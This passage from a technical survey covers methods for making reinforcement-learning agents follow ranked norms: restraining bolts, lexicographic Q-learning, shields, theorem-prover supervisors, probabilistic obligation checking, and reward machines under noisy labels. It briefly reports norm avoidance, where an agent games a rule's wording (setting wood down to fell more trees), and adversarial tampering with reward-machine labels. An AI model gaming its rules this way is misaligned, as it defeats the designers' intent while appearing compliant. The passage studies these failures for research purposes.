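subject to w⃗ · V⃗(π*) ≥ w⃗ · V⃗(π) + ε for every other policy π on the hull, and every rᵢ > 0

Here V⃗(π) is the policy's vector of values, and ε is a small positive margin. With ε = 1, the example has two conditions:

- The short route must beat the rich one: 40 − r₂ ≥ 100 − 2r₂ + 1, so r₂ ≥ 61.
- The short route must beat staying at home: 40 − r₂ ≥ −r₁ + 1, so r₁ ≥ r₂ − 39.

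The smallest penalties are r₂ = 61 and r₁ = 22. The agent then trains with ordinary Q-learning on its own reward minus these penalties.

This method computes the penalties by value iteration, which requires known transition probabilities. That step therefore needs a model of the environment, although Neufeld and colleagues present the method as one for agents without a model. Value iteration also finds the value of the policy that the agent will then learn.

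The hull can contain up to |A|^|S| policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With four actions and ten states, that is more than a million, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. Neufeld and colleagues describe the computational demand as steep, and reduce it in practice by considering only states the agent can reach.

### Why the higher-ranked norm can have the smaller penalty

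In the example, the deadline ranks above the ban on danger, but its penalty is only about a third as large. The danger penalty alone has to outweigh the extra 60 points on the rich route. The 40 points that the merchant earns at the market also favor meeting the deadline, so the deadline penalty only has to cover the rest of the danger penalty. The size of a penalty therefore depends on how strongly the other rewards favor breaking the norm, as well as on the norm's rank.

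Reversing the ranking lowers the danger penalty. The merchant should then stay at home. Setting r₂ = 51 and r₁ very small is enough to achieve this, because he no longer has to prefer one entry into danger to two.

Neufeld and colleagues found the same pattern in the Travelling Merchant game. They ranked the duty to reach the market before sundown above the ban on dangerous squares, and the program returned penalties of 15.5 for the deadline and 57.5 for danger. After 10,000 episodes of tabular learning on the small grid, the merchant crossed the unavoidable dangerous square, took a route with fewer resources to avoid the other, and reached the market in time. Computing the two penalties took about 2.5 hours on one processor core, with less than 256 GB of memory.

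The ban on danger alone can't make the merchant take the short route. In the invented example, the short route beats the rich one only if r₂ is above 60, and it beats staying at home only if r₂ is below 40. No value meets both conditions, so with a single penalty the merchant either takes the rich route or stays at home. The short route isn't on the convex hull of this simpler problem, and *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that trying different fixed weights can find only policies on the hull. Adding the deadline as a separate objective puts the short route on the hull.

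The smallest sufficient penalties can also stop working when rewards change. Suppose the market's rewards fall, so that the short route earns 20 points and the rich route 80. With the old penalties of 22 and 61, staying at home gives −22, the short route −41 and the rich route −42. The merchant now stays at home, breaking the higher-ranked norm to obey the lower-ranked one. With penalties of 1,000 and 100, the merchant would take the short route under both sets of rewards, but larger penalties can make learning harder, as the experiments with invisible paths showed.

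In this conflict, the merchant still loses 57.5 points for entering danger, even though a more important norm requires it. Neufeld considered a different treatment in 2022. Her earlier method uses a deontic theorem prover to identify unlawful actions, and an overridden norm has no effect. She gives the example of a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. Penalising the parent serves no purpose, but if an agent causes the conflict itself, a smaller penalty for the overridden norm would encourage it to avoid such situations. Neither method can distinguish conflicts the agent caused from those it didn't.

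### Changing the norms after training

In a second case, Neufeld and colleagues computed penalties for the pacifist merchant of 2.9 for entering danger and 67.7 for not unloading, under either ranking. The group had previously set these penalties by hand at 5 and 120.

The third case was a ban on taking wood, with a computed penalty of 88.1. An exception for a merchant with no wood carried a reward of 88.1 but took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second once the exception applied, and left the rest alone.

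This works because the agent keeps a separate Q-table for each norm. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + Σ rᵢ · f(φᵢ, t) · Qᵢ(s, a)

where Q estimates the task return, Qᵢ estimates the negative of the future discounted count of violations of norm i, and f(φᵢ, t) is 1 if that norm is in force at step t and 0 otherwise. Suspending a norm means setting its factor to 0. The designer may have to solve the linear program again, but doesn't have to repeat the convex hull computation or retrain the agent.

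None of the paper's theorems covers an agent whose norms change in this way. Neufeld and colleagues' Q-tables estimate what happens under the policy trained with the original norms. Suppose a ban covers two gates in a row, with a treasure behind the second. A merchant trained under the ban would turn back at the second gate, so his Q-table gives passing the first a low value. If the designer suspends the ban, the merchant still won't go through the first gate, because his estimates are still based on turning back at the second. By a standard result on policy improvement, the adjusted policy is at least as good under the new norms as the old policy, but finding the best policy can take more training.

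### What the theorems guarantee

Neufeld and colleagues prove four theorems about these bolts:

1. A policy that is optimal for every norm at once minimises the expected discounted count of violations of each norm.
2. Such a policy exists if every state offers at least one action that is optimal for all the norms. This condition rules out conflicts.
3. A prioritized compliance policy exists for any ranked set of norms, even if they conflict.
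4. With the computed penalties, every optimal policy is a prioritized compliance policy.

The fourth theorem makes the ranking effective, but the count of violations being minimised is discounted. With γ = 0.9, a single breach at step 5 counts as 0.59, while a breach at every step from step 28 onwards, forever, counts as only 0.52. A policy that minimises this count may therefore avoid one early breach even if that leads to endless later ones.

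Discounting also encourages the agent to delay an unavoidable breach. If the merchant crosses the dangerous square at step 3, the breach counts as 0.73, but at step 8 it counts as 0.43. Among the policies that reach the market before sundown, the definition therefore favours one that waits as long as the deadline allows, if the map lets the merchant wait. The delay to his trade does not change this, because the task ranks below the norms.

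The count is also an average over episodes. Suppose one policy breaks a norm once in every episode, and another breaks it 90 times in one episode out of a hundred and never in the rest. Without discounting, the averages are 1 and 0.9, so the second policy ranks higher under the theorem. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* distinguishes objectives that let good episodes make up for a bad one from objectives that score each episode on its own totals. The two kinds coincide when the weights are fixed, so a designer who wants to rule out terrible episodes needs a non-linear measure.

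Finally, the theorem assumes that the linear program includes a condition for every state, but in the merchant's game the program includes conditions only for the single start state. The guarantee therefore covers only the states that the learned policy reaches. If somebody forced the merchant off his usual path to test how he behaves after a breach, the penalties might no longer enforce the ranking.

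### Strict rankings of temporal formulas

In *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) rank formulas by priority and compare policies by their probability of satisfying each whole formula, not by the number of violations. The agent maximises the probability of satisfying the first formula, then that of the second among the policies that are best for the first, and so on. The researchers extend their earlier work on Büchi automata to turn this ranking into a single reward, so that ordinary model-free learning algorithms can use it.

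In one of their examples, a robot moves one or two squares at a time, with probability p of moving two. It has to keep visiting certain fields forever, avoid dangerous fields and eventually reach a charger. The figures below use p = 0.5.

- If visiting ranks first, danger second and charging third, the robot satisfies them with probabilities 1, 0.75 and 0.25.
- If visiting ranks first and the other two rank equally, the probabilities are 1, 0.5 and 1.
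- If avoiding danger ranks first, the robot never enters a dangerous field, but it keeps up its visits with probability only 0.5.

In another scenario, on a 4 × 4 grid, the robot can't keep visiting all four numbered fields without eventually entering danger. The second objective then has probability 0 whatever the robot does, so the robot has no reason to limit how often it enters danger. An ordered restraining bolt would still give it a reason to, because each entry adds to the count.

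Hahn and colleagues also support weighted objectives. In their example, an agent can flip two coins together up to four times or set both to heads. The first objective is that the first coin, which has a 1/12 chance of heads, never lands heads. The second is that the second coin, which has a 1/4 chance, eventually lands heads. If the first objective has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the best policy is not to flip. With equal weights, the best policy is to flip four times, and with the original weights reversed, it is to set both coins to heads. Unlike a ranking, the weights let the agent accept some risk to one objective for the sake of the other.

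Kazemi, Perez, Somenzi and colleagues avoid discounting. Their agent first maximises the probability of satisfying a formula, then maximises average reward among the policies that achieve that probability. However, the method works only for absolute liveness properties, which excludes prohibitions and open-ended duties.

### Lexicographic Q-learning

An agent can also apply the ranking directly when it chooses an action. In 2022, Neufeld used *thresholded lexicographic Q-learning*, with one Q-table for violations and another for the task. The general method caps each value at a threshold Cᵢ:

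CQᵢ(s, a) = min(Qᵢ(s, a), Cᵢ)

The agent picks the action with the highest task value from those with the highest capped norm value. Violations never have positive values, so capping the norm values at a threshold of 0 leaves them unchanged and gives the norms strict priority.

The size of the penalty makes no difference to the lexicographic agent. Multiplying it by ten multiplies every value in the violation table by ten, which leaves the order of the actions the same. Neufeld proves that the set of policies with the best norm value is the same for any penalty, so the objection about penalty size does not apply to this agent. An agent that adds weighted values together still needs a large enough weight, so the problem of choosing the penalty becomes one of choosing the weight.

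Neufeld compared the two versions in a tiny Pac-Man game with one ghost, where a norm forbade eating the ghost. After 9,000 training games, both learned the same policy. They won 82% of 1,000 test games and ate an average of 0.142 ghosts per game. An agent without the norm won 68.5% and ate an average of 0.851.

In a larger maze with two ghosts, Neufeld replaced the tables with approximate value functions. The weighted agent won 91.9% of its games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game. The lexicographic agent never left its starting position, because any move carried some risk of a later violation and standing still carried none. Like the merchant who circles near his home, it had obeyed the ranking exactly.

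Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, loosened the ranking with a tolerance τ, following an algorithm by Skalse and colleagues. The agent keeps every action whose norm value is within τ of the best one, then picks the one with the highest task value. A penalty fails to prevent a breach when the gain is large, whereas a tolerance lets the agent take a small risk of a breach for any gain, however small. If τ corresponds to a 5% chance of one violation, the agent accepts a 4% chance for a single extra point.

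Schiehl trained five tabular agents and five neural networks for 19,000 games each in the tiny maze, then tested each for 1,000 games. The tabular agents ate an average of 37.4 ghosts per 1,000 games, and the neural networks ate 1.2. Both types won about 95% of their games. The best network committed frequent violations at first, peaking after about 2,000 training games. Schiehl attributes this mainly to how he set the tolerance.

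His agents did worse in the full-sized maze. Even the network without norms won only about 17% of its games there, so the ranking can't be the only reason.

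## Enforcing or checking norms outside the reward

A reward machine can cover any norm whose violation a finite automaton can detect from the labels. However, it acts only during training, when the agent usually has to break norms to learn the penalties. Its guarantee of compliance depends on the size of those penalties and on how well the agent learns, and its states add to what the agent has to learn. Other methods block unlawful actions while the agent runs, replace the automaton with a theorem prover, or check a finished policy against a formula and repair it.

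### Shields

A shield is a program that sits between the agent and its environment and replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. For the rule □¬collide, *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a shield that overrides the agent's choice with "turn right".

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds shields from temporal-logic formulas. It needs an *abstraction*, a simplified model of the environment that shows what each action might lead to. For a safety formula, the standard construction works backwards from the breach:

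1. Combine the formula's automaton with the abstraction, as in a product MDP.
2. Mark every pair in which the automaton is in its trap state as lost.
3. Mark a pair as lost if every action available there could lead to a lost pair.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes.
5. During the run, block any action that could lead to a lost pair.

If the starting pair isn't lost, the agent always has an action left and never breaks the rule, even in its first training episode. This guarantee comes from the abstraction, which has to include everything that can really happen. No finite number of trials could justify an unlimited "never". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls the need for such a model the method's main downside. In its experiments, the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and most learned better.

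Shields suit prohibitions and duties with deadlines. They can't enforce an open-ended duty to return an axe, because the duty's automaton has no trap state, so it is never too late to return it. Shields also can't enforce a norm when a breach is unavoidable. If the merchant has to keep moving towards the market, he can't avoid breaching □¬at_danger from his starting pair, so no shield exists. If he can stay near home, a shield exists, but it keeps him there.

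A shield also doesn't teach the agent to comply. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested this in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* on 24 random 12 × 12 grids. Each grid had ten coins worth 5 points, and the agent had to avoid them all with a probability above 0.75. When agents explored behind a shield and learned only from the task reward, their policies complied with an average probability below 0.2 without the shield, so such a shield has to stay on for as long as the agent runs.

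### The normative supervisor

Somebody has to work out all the exceptions before compiling a formula into a shield. The normative supervisor, which kept the pacifist merchant on his intended path, leaves this work to SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. Neufeld describes how, at each step, the supervisor translates the agent's observations into facts, adds the norms as rules, and removes the actions that don't comply. The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. If no action complies, the agent chooses from those that violate the fewest norms.

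The rules can stay close to the original norms. A strong permission becomes a *defeater*, a rule that blocks a conclusion without establishing its opposite. A ranking settles direct conflicts between rules, and constitutive norms connect the agent's actions to more abstract terms. The supervisor can be attached to a trained agent and can record the circumstances of every violation and the actions that were available.

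The supervisor at first handled constitutive norms poorly, because it removed an action only if SPINdle could prove that the action was forbidden. Suppose the merchant has to negotiate with the bandits, and both unloading his goods and singing count as negotiating. He can take only one action at a time, so an obligation to unload would forbid singing, and an obligation to sing would forbid unloading. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) instead adds each possible action to the facts in turn. The action is a violation if SPINdle can then prove that something is obligatory but can't prove that it holds. Fighting is therefore a violation, while unloading and singing are allowed because each counts as negotiating.

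More seriously, a supervisor that judges one action at a time can allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route uses a private road. The supervisor stops the car only at the entrance, so it has to turn back and find another way. If the road leading there is one-way, the car can only trespass or reverse illegally. The supervisor allowed the turn into the one-way road because the turn itself broke no norm. The car's Q-values didn't discourage the turn either, because it had learned them without the norms.

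A shield would have blocked the turn, because every action on the one-way road leads to a breach and step 3 therefore marks the road as lost. But the shield requires an abstraction of the road network, whereas the supervisor needs only the current labels and the list of actions.

The same weakness appeared in the group's Pac-Man experiments, where every violation under the supervisor happened in a state where no compliant action was left. In a smaller maze, adding the supervisor to a trained player also sharply reduced the player's wins and average score.

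### Rewards from a theorem prover

An agent can learn to avoid such dead ends if the prover also checks its actions during training. In Neufeld's *norm-guided reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a reward of −1 for any action that violates a norm and 0 otherwise. The lexicographic method described earlier ranks these rewards above the task. The penalty for trespassing then lowers the norm value of the turn into the one-way road, so the car learns to avoid that turn.

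Agents trained this way and run with the supervisor committed fewer unavoidable violations and performed their tasks better than agents that had only the supervisor. In a dissertation, Neufeld calls the two techniques "effective, albeit flawed" and recommends combining them.

One flaw, as in the example of the missed meeting, is that every unlawful action receives the same penalty. When Neufeld trained the pacifist merchant this way on the small grid, he avoided the second dangerous square but fought the bandits on the first. Fighting and unloading both earned −1 there, and fighting let him keep his goods. Neufeld therefore added *violation counting*, which chooses an action in three stages:

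1. Keep the actions with the highest long-term norm value.
2. Among these, keep the actions that violate the fewest norms at this step.
3. Among these, take the action with the highest task value.

With this change, the merchant unloaded. On another map, he could either enter an avoidable dangerous square or go around it and have to cross two others later. He entered the avoidable one, which kept the total number of breaches down. This result depends on the discount factor and the distances. With γ = 0.9, two breaches seven steps later count as 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96 of an immediate breach, so the merchant would go around.

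The norm value counts *steps* with a violation, however many norms each step violates, and the second stage only breaks ties. Neufeld's claim that the policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations is therefore true only if no step violates more than one norm. Suppose the bandits leave at once if the merchant fights but stay for one more turn if he unloads. Fighting then violates two norms in one step, while unloading violates one norm in each of two steps. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of violations is 2 for fighting and 1.9 for unloading. The merchant still fights, because the first stage counts one step with a violation for fighting and two for unloading. Restraining bolts avoid this problem by giving each norm its own penalty.

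Calling a theorem prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld replaced the calls with a precomputed table, the *normative filter*. It lists how many violations each action results in under each combination of the propositions that the norms mention. Building the table took 484 milliseconds.

| Training episodes | Time with the prover | Time with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 733 ms | 3 ms |
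| 1,500 | 2,259 ms | 10 ms |
| 3,000 | 4,542 ms | 21 ms |

The filter saves time even for 500 episodes, counting the time needed to build it. But the work doubles with each added proposition, as it does for the formula generator described earlier, and the merchant's norms mention very few propositions.

The prover can't handle duties with deadlines, because it uses only the present labels and the chosen action. Neufeld leaves temporal obligations to future work. To apply the rule "if you borrowed it, return it", the prover would need a present label showing that the axe is borrowed.

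### Obligations that follow from a policy

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take a different approach, with a logic that describes what an agent ought to do given its rewards. *Expected Act Utilitarian* deontic logic (EAU) belongs to the family of *stit* logics, whose name stands for "sees to it that". It describes outcomes in PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities. For example,

P≥0.75[¬◇playground]

means that the agent avoids the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. For any such formula φ, the 2024 paper defines a *strategic obligation*:

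⊗[α s-stit: φ] is true if and only if every optimal policy of agent α guarantees φ.

This makes an agent's obligations follow from its rewards, so a merchant whose best policy involves felling trees *ought* to fell trees. Checking such a formula tests whether the designer's rewards produce the intended duties, not whether those duties are right.

The paper's main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The quickest route passes over a playground, so the drone has no obligation to avoid it.

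The logic also covers duties that arise after a failure, because an optimal policy specifies what to do in every state. In the forced-breach test mentioned earlier, a drone that moved north instead of reaching the checkpoint then had a duty to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6.

Checking an obligation takes three steps:

1. Value iteration finds an optimal policy.
2. The program deletes every action that the policy doesn't use, which leaves a Markov chain, a random process without choices.
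3. A model checker called Storm tests whether this chain satisfies φ.

If several policies are optimal, the program checks only one of them, so it can report an obligation that the definition doesn't support. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge this and suggest checking every optimal policy where it matters. Checking each of the seven obligations with published times took 21 to 25 seconds on a model of a pole balanced on a cart, with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions. The answer is exact for the model, but the designer needs the model's transition probabilities.

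### Repairing the policy

If the drone lacks the intended obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change its policy but not its reward. They calculate how small changes to the probability of each action in each state would affect the probability of satisfying φ. While the probability of satisfying φ is below the required level, the program makes the changes that raise it fastest. Once it is high enough, the program makes changes that raise the expected return instead.

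Without the constraint, the drone's best expected return was 142. Alternating between the two kinds of change brought its probability of avoiding the playground to around 0.75, with a return of almost 120. Averaging them at every step brought the probability close to 1 but reduced the return to below 110. In the random grids, where the agent had to discover the rewards, the alternating method brought the average probability of compliance close to the threshold but not above it.

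The repaired policies have no memory, which makes exceptions to a norm hard to handle. In another test, the drone was allowed to fly over the playground if it first visited a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. Visiting the checkpoint gave a return below 40 because the policy couldn't switch to the faster route afterwards, so the program selected a policy that avoided the playground. A reward machine with a state for "inspected" would let the drone change its route after the visit.

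The formula for this exception is also looser than the rule:

P≥0.75[◇playground] → P≥0.9[◇checkpoint]

It compares two probabilities over all flights, without linking the events on any one flight. A drone satisfies it by crossing the playground on every flight and visiting the checkpoint on nine out of ten, even though the tenth flight carries uninspected cargo.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build the constraint into policy improvement, a standard method that improves a policy one state at a time. Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies a PCTL formula with at least the required probability λ. At each state, it discards any action that would leave the probability of satisfying the formula below λ, then switches to the best remaining action if that raises the expected return. It stops when no permitted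 switch would raise the expected return.

The resulting policy can be far from the best one. In a test problem with six states, the algorithm stopped at a return of 26.03, while the best policy that satisfied the constraint had a return of 78.71. Random switches sometimes helped it get past such stopping points. On the harder task of reaching a goal without entering a hazard, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. Makarova and Abbas found the best policies by trying every possibility, which is feasible only for tiny problems.

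They prove that, without random switches, the algorithm always ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and can't be improved by any single permitted switch. But the proof seems to have a gap, because the algorithm checks the threshold λ at the state where it switches actions, while the constraint applies at the start. Suppose λ is 0.75 and the agent reaches a junction with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. At the junction, a safe action succeeds with probability 1 and a higher-reward action with probability 0.8. The algorithm permits the higher-reward action because 0.8 is above λ, but the probability of success from the start then falls from 0.9 to 0.72, which is below λ. A final model check would catch this violation.

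### A pipeline with several advisers

So far, a single designer has decided which exceptions apply. Benoît Alcaraz's 2026 thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, presents an architecture called π-NoCCHIO, in which advisers representing different stakeholders, such as the user, the police and the manufacturer, argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. For instance, one might say that a taxi may speed because its passenger needs to get to a hospital, and another that the speed limit still applies because the road passes a school. The program resolves these arguments and turns the verdict into a reward signal. The agent learns from this signal much as in Neufeld's norm-guided method, which the thesis builds on. Another part of the pipeline extracts exceptions from data.

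The thesis also examines *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games the norms instead of following them as intended. Suppose the merchant may fell a tree only when he carries no wood. He could put his wood down, fell another tree and then pick up both loads. He would not break the rule, so neither a theorem prover nor a reward machine for the rule would penalise him.

The evaluation tests each part separately. The architecture runs in a simulated taxi environment, where the thesis compares the rewards and violations of two variants of the agent during training. The measures against norm avoidance run in small MDPs that differ in three respects:

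- whether the agent or something else makes the exception apply
- whether the agent can reach its goal without relying on the exception
- whether a second goal requires the agent to pass through a state that makes the exception apply

The last condition matters because an agent pursuing a legitimate second goal can look like it is avoiding a norm. The separate tests don't show how the taxi would behave if the pipeline extracted the wrong exceptions.

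### What each method can express

The table compares what each alternative and a reward machine can express.

| Alternative | What it expresses that a reward machine doesn't | What a reward machine expresses that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | An action is unavailable, however much the agent would gain from it | One breach is worse than another, and some conduct after a breach is better than the rest |
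| Theorem prover | Norms, exceptions and definitions are separate statements that together determine what is obligatory | A duty depends on earlier steps that the labels don't record |
| EAU with PCTL | An outcome must have a certain probability across runs | A sequence of events earns a reward within a single run |

PCTL can therefore express the merchant's duty to give three job applicants an equal chance, which no Markov reward can make uniquely optimal. But neither repair method can yet handle this duty, because the 2024 algorithm handles only one probability bound and the 2025 algorithm considers only deterministic policies. PCTL also can't directly give the probability of visiting the rock and *then* the market, because each of its probability operators covers only one such temporal step. A three-state reward machine can track this sequence.

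Some of these strengths can be combined. An automaton could record that the merchant has borrowed an axe and pass this to a theorem prover as a fact. The prover could then apply the exceptions and definitions, so the designer wouldn't have to build them into the automaton. Combining reward machines with PCTL looks harder. Makarova and Abbas note that automata for PCTL formulas are much more complex, and leave open whether these automata can be turned into rewards.

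## Where the propositions and the rules come from

Shields, theorem provers and reward machines all act on labels. If the labelling function outputs at_danger for a safe square, they all enforce the wrong thing. This happened with the robot arm that kept receiving orders to move a cube out of a cell the cube wasn't in. Someone also has to supply the rules and decide which observable facts count as harm, theft or consent.

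### How one wrong label spreads

A wrong reading makes one reward wrong in an ordinary reward function, but in a reward machine it can also change the machine's state, on which all later rewards depend. How long the error lasts depends on the machine.

| Machine | Wrong label | Consequence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The merchant's four-state machine | A false report of felling | He earns nothing at the market and loses nothing for real felling | To the end of the episode |
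| "If you borrowed it, return it" | A missed return | A traveller who has returned the axe loses 40 points at the gate | Until the next correct report of a return |
| A restraining bolt that resets after each breach | A false report of felling | One undeserved penalty | One step |

If each step has a 0.01 probability of a false report of felling, about 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one. Resetting the automaton therefore also limits the damage from incorrect labels.

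Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of random labelling errors. He trained neural-network agents with correct labels in three small simulated worlds, where they saw only part of their surroundings. He then tested them with two kinds of noise, one that added false events to the labels and one that hid true events. The table gives failure rates for the agents trained with reward shaping, with ten agents per world and 1,000 episodes each. These agents never failed when the labels were correct.

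| World | False events in 1%, 10%, 50% of labels | Hidden events in 1%, 10%, 50% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 1.5%, 15.0%, 50.5% | 0.2%, 1.6%, 11.9% |
| Keys World | 2.0%, 17.5%, 79.2% | 1.2%, 10.3%, 63.6% |
| Symbol World | 0.1%, 0.9%, 7.2% | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% |

Symbol World has the lowest failure rates. The agent reads an instruction that names a symbol and where to collect it, and the machine stores the instruction as its state. In every failure under false events, the agent collected a wrong symbol, and failed runs took about as long as successful ones. Nodari attributes these failures to a false event arriving while the machine was waiting for the instruction. The agent then carried out the wrong task competently, and later noise made no difference. Nodari also found that deliberate tampering with labels can mislead such agents, often more effectively than random noise.

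### Probabilities in place of labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* replaces each true-or-false label with a probability. Its office example shows why even a good sensor leaves a lot of doubt. Two of the 108 squares have a coffee machine, and the sensor gives the right answer 99% of the time, whether or not there is one. When it reports coffee, the probability that there really is some is only

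(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

An agent may breach a norm much less often than it encounters a coffee machine. If one step in 1,000 involves harm and the harm sensor is as accurate as the coffee-machine sensor, only 9% of its alarms are correct. An agent that loses 40 points per alarm then loses an average of about 0.4 points per harmless step to false alarms, however carefully it behaves, which gives it a reason to end the episode early.

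With uncertain labels, the machine's state is uncertain too. The program therefore keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each machine state, and updates it after every step:

b′(u′) = Σ P(σ) · b(u), summed over every u and σ with δᵤ(u, σ) = u′

where P(σ) is the probability of the label σ. After the sensor reports coffee, the belief is about 65% in "has coffee" and 35% in the starting state. The policy network receives these probabilities along with its observation, and the reward is the average over the possible transitions.

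The method, Prob-IRM, also learns the reward machine. It draws ten definite traces from each uncertain one, and a logic-programming system called ILASP searches for a simple machine that classifies most of them correctly. ILASP can leave an unlikely trace unexplained in exchange for a penalty, so that the machine doesn't gain extra states to account for sensor errors. Prob-IRM learns a new machine when its final belief about the machine's state in recent episodes is a poor match for how those episodes ended.

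The researchers tested this on three office-grid tasks and three water-world tasks, mostly with a single noisy sensor, which detected the first event the agent needed. At confidence levels of 100% and 90%, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten machine, although it took longer to learn. At 80%, it fell behind on the hardest office task, which was to visit four locations in order. An older method that treats every label as certain did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with noise. When all the sensors had 80% confidence, Prob-IRM handled sequences of up to three locations, but its performance fell at four and dropped sharply at five.

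These percentages seem to give the chance that a reported event is real, not the sensor's accuracy. For the two coffee machines, 80% confidence would correspond to a sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time, so even the noisiest setting has a very good sensor by the standards of most real detectors.

In another test, the researchers trained simple classifiers to do the labelling and measured their F1 scores, which combine false and missed detections and equal 1 for a perfect detector. The average score was 0.94 for coffee but 0.59 for the decorations, the only thing the agent had to avoid. Neither Prob-IRM nor the handwritten machine produced the best policy with these labels.

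The method is awkward for norms in two ways. First, it assumes that whether each episode ended in success, in failure or unfinished is known with certainty. The paper suggests that a human supervisor could judge this. For a norm, the supervisor would have to know whether the agent broke it, which is the information the labels were supposed to provide, though judging each episode once is less work than judging every step.

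The other is that small doubts add up in a trap state. Suppose the probability of a breach is 0.0001 at each step on which the sensor reports nothing. The belief that the merchant has broken a permanent ban can only grow, and it reaches 50% after about 6,900 such steps. Prob-IRM ends the episode when the belief in terminal states reaches 50%. The researchers saw a similar effect in the coffee task when all the relevant sensors were noisy: the belief that the task was finished built up and ended episodes too soon. The handwritten machine did worse than a learned one in which this belief grew more slowly.

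### Formulas that read the observation

Another way to deal with the labelling function is to do without it. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, put formulas about the environment state on the machine's transitions. In place of at_danger, a transition might have the condition

x ≥ 4 ∧ x < 5 ∧ y ≥ 2 ∧ y < 3

where x and y are the merchant's coordinates. In each machine state, exactly one transition has to apply to any observation. With such a machine, tabular Q-learning converges under its usual conditions, and it can use counterfactual experience as before.

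An algorithm can also learn the reward machine. It starts with a single-state machine and trains the agent. When the environment's rewards in a run differ from those the machine predicts, the algorithm stores the run as a counterexample, and a solver looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards of all stored runs. Training then restarts. The user supplies either finished formulas or a template, such as a box with unknown borders, for which the solver fills in the numbers.

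Krug and Neider prove that the learned machine eventually gives the right rewards on every run that can occur, provided that every state sequence keeps recurring and the templates can express the true conditions. In their office grid, both versions found an equivalent machine and an optimal policy. In a continuous version of the office, the template method misplaced some borders by at most about 0.002 units, and the policies were good but not optimal. All the tasks involved reaching places in a certain order. In one, a car has to climb a hill, stop in the valley and climb another hill.

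The method can learn a norm only if the environment already deducts points for breaches, so something must already detect them. The learned condition also describes a place without the reason for avoiding it. If the bandits move to another square, a rule about at_danger will apply there as long as the square is labelled correctly, but the learned box of coordinates will still forbid the old square.

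### What counts as what

Norms often use terms that no sensor reports. A ban on deforestation needs a constitutive norm, such as "picking up wood counts as deforestation", to connect it to something the merchant does. The designer can put that rule in one of three places:

- In the labelling function, which then reports *deforestation* whenever the merchant picks up wood. The formula □¬deforestation stays close to the law, but the definition sits in program code.
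- In the formula, which becomes □¬pick_up_wood. The labels stay simple, but the word "deforestation" has disappeared.
- In a separate set of rules, from which a theorem prover works out the formula before training or judges each action during the run.

The third arrangement is the easiest to revise. If the town decides that clearing dead wood doesn't count as deforestation, the designer adds an exception to one rule, and it applies to every norm that mentions deforestation.

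A definition can also fail to capture the norm's purpose. Under the rule above, the merchant in the 2022 game can fell every tree without a breach as long as he leaves the wood on the ground. Even an automaton that implemented this ban correctly would not prevent him from clearing the forest.

### Acts and changes of state

The same game described each action by the labels before and after it, so for a merchant who already had wood, the ban on felling became in effect

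□¬(has_wood ∧ at_tree ∧ X at_wood)

The formula forbids more than felling, because three different events fit its pattern:

| Event | Labels before and after | Did the merchant fell a tree? |
|---|---|---|
| He fells the tree | at_tree, then at_wood | yes |
| He walks to a square with wood on it | at_tree, then at_wood | no |
| A storm blows the tree down beside him | at_tree, then at_wood | no |

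Adding his position to the labels would distinguish the walk from the other two, but not the storm from the felling. Adding the chosen action, as the group did later, distinguishes all three. Krug and Neider's conditions depend only on the state, so they have the earlier problem unless the state happens to record what the agent did.

However, a ban that uses action labels can forbid too little. A merchant who pays somebody else to fell the tree, or cuts the roots so that it falls the next day, never performs the action *extract*. Action labels are needed to ban an action itself, but a ban on causing a result requires labels for results and some account of who caused them.

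### Harm and consent

"Harm" is hard to label in large part because it may appear long after the act that caused it, while the labelling function covers only one step, (s, a, s′). If the merchant sells spoiled meat on Monday and the buyer falls ill on Tuesday, a label on Tuesday's step attaches the penalty to whatever the merchant is doing then. An automaton can record the sale, but only if some label already marks the meat as spoiled.

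Harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which no trace contains. A doctor who causes nausea with a drug that saves the patient's life has usually done no harm overall, whereas the same nausea from a useless drug is harm. In a grid game, the programmer can compute the alternative from the transition probabilities, but in a hospital people argue about what it would have been.

An automaton can represent consent by moving to "consented" when a person agrees and back when they withdraw, but the label *agrees* is hard to define. A nod may count as consent to having one's coat taken but not to surgery, and even a signature may not count if the person didn't understand the document or couldn't safely refuse. Nobody has listed all the contexts and exceptions in these counts-as rules, and courts keep adding to them, so a labelling function fixed before training captures only what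 "consent" meant when the function was fixed.

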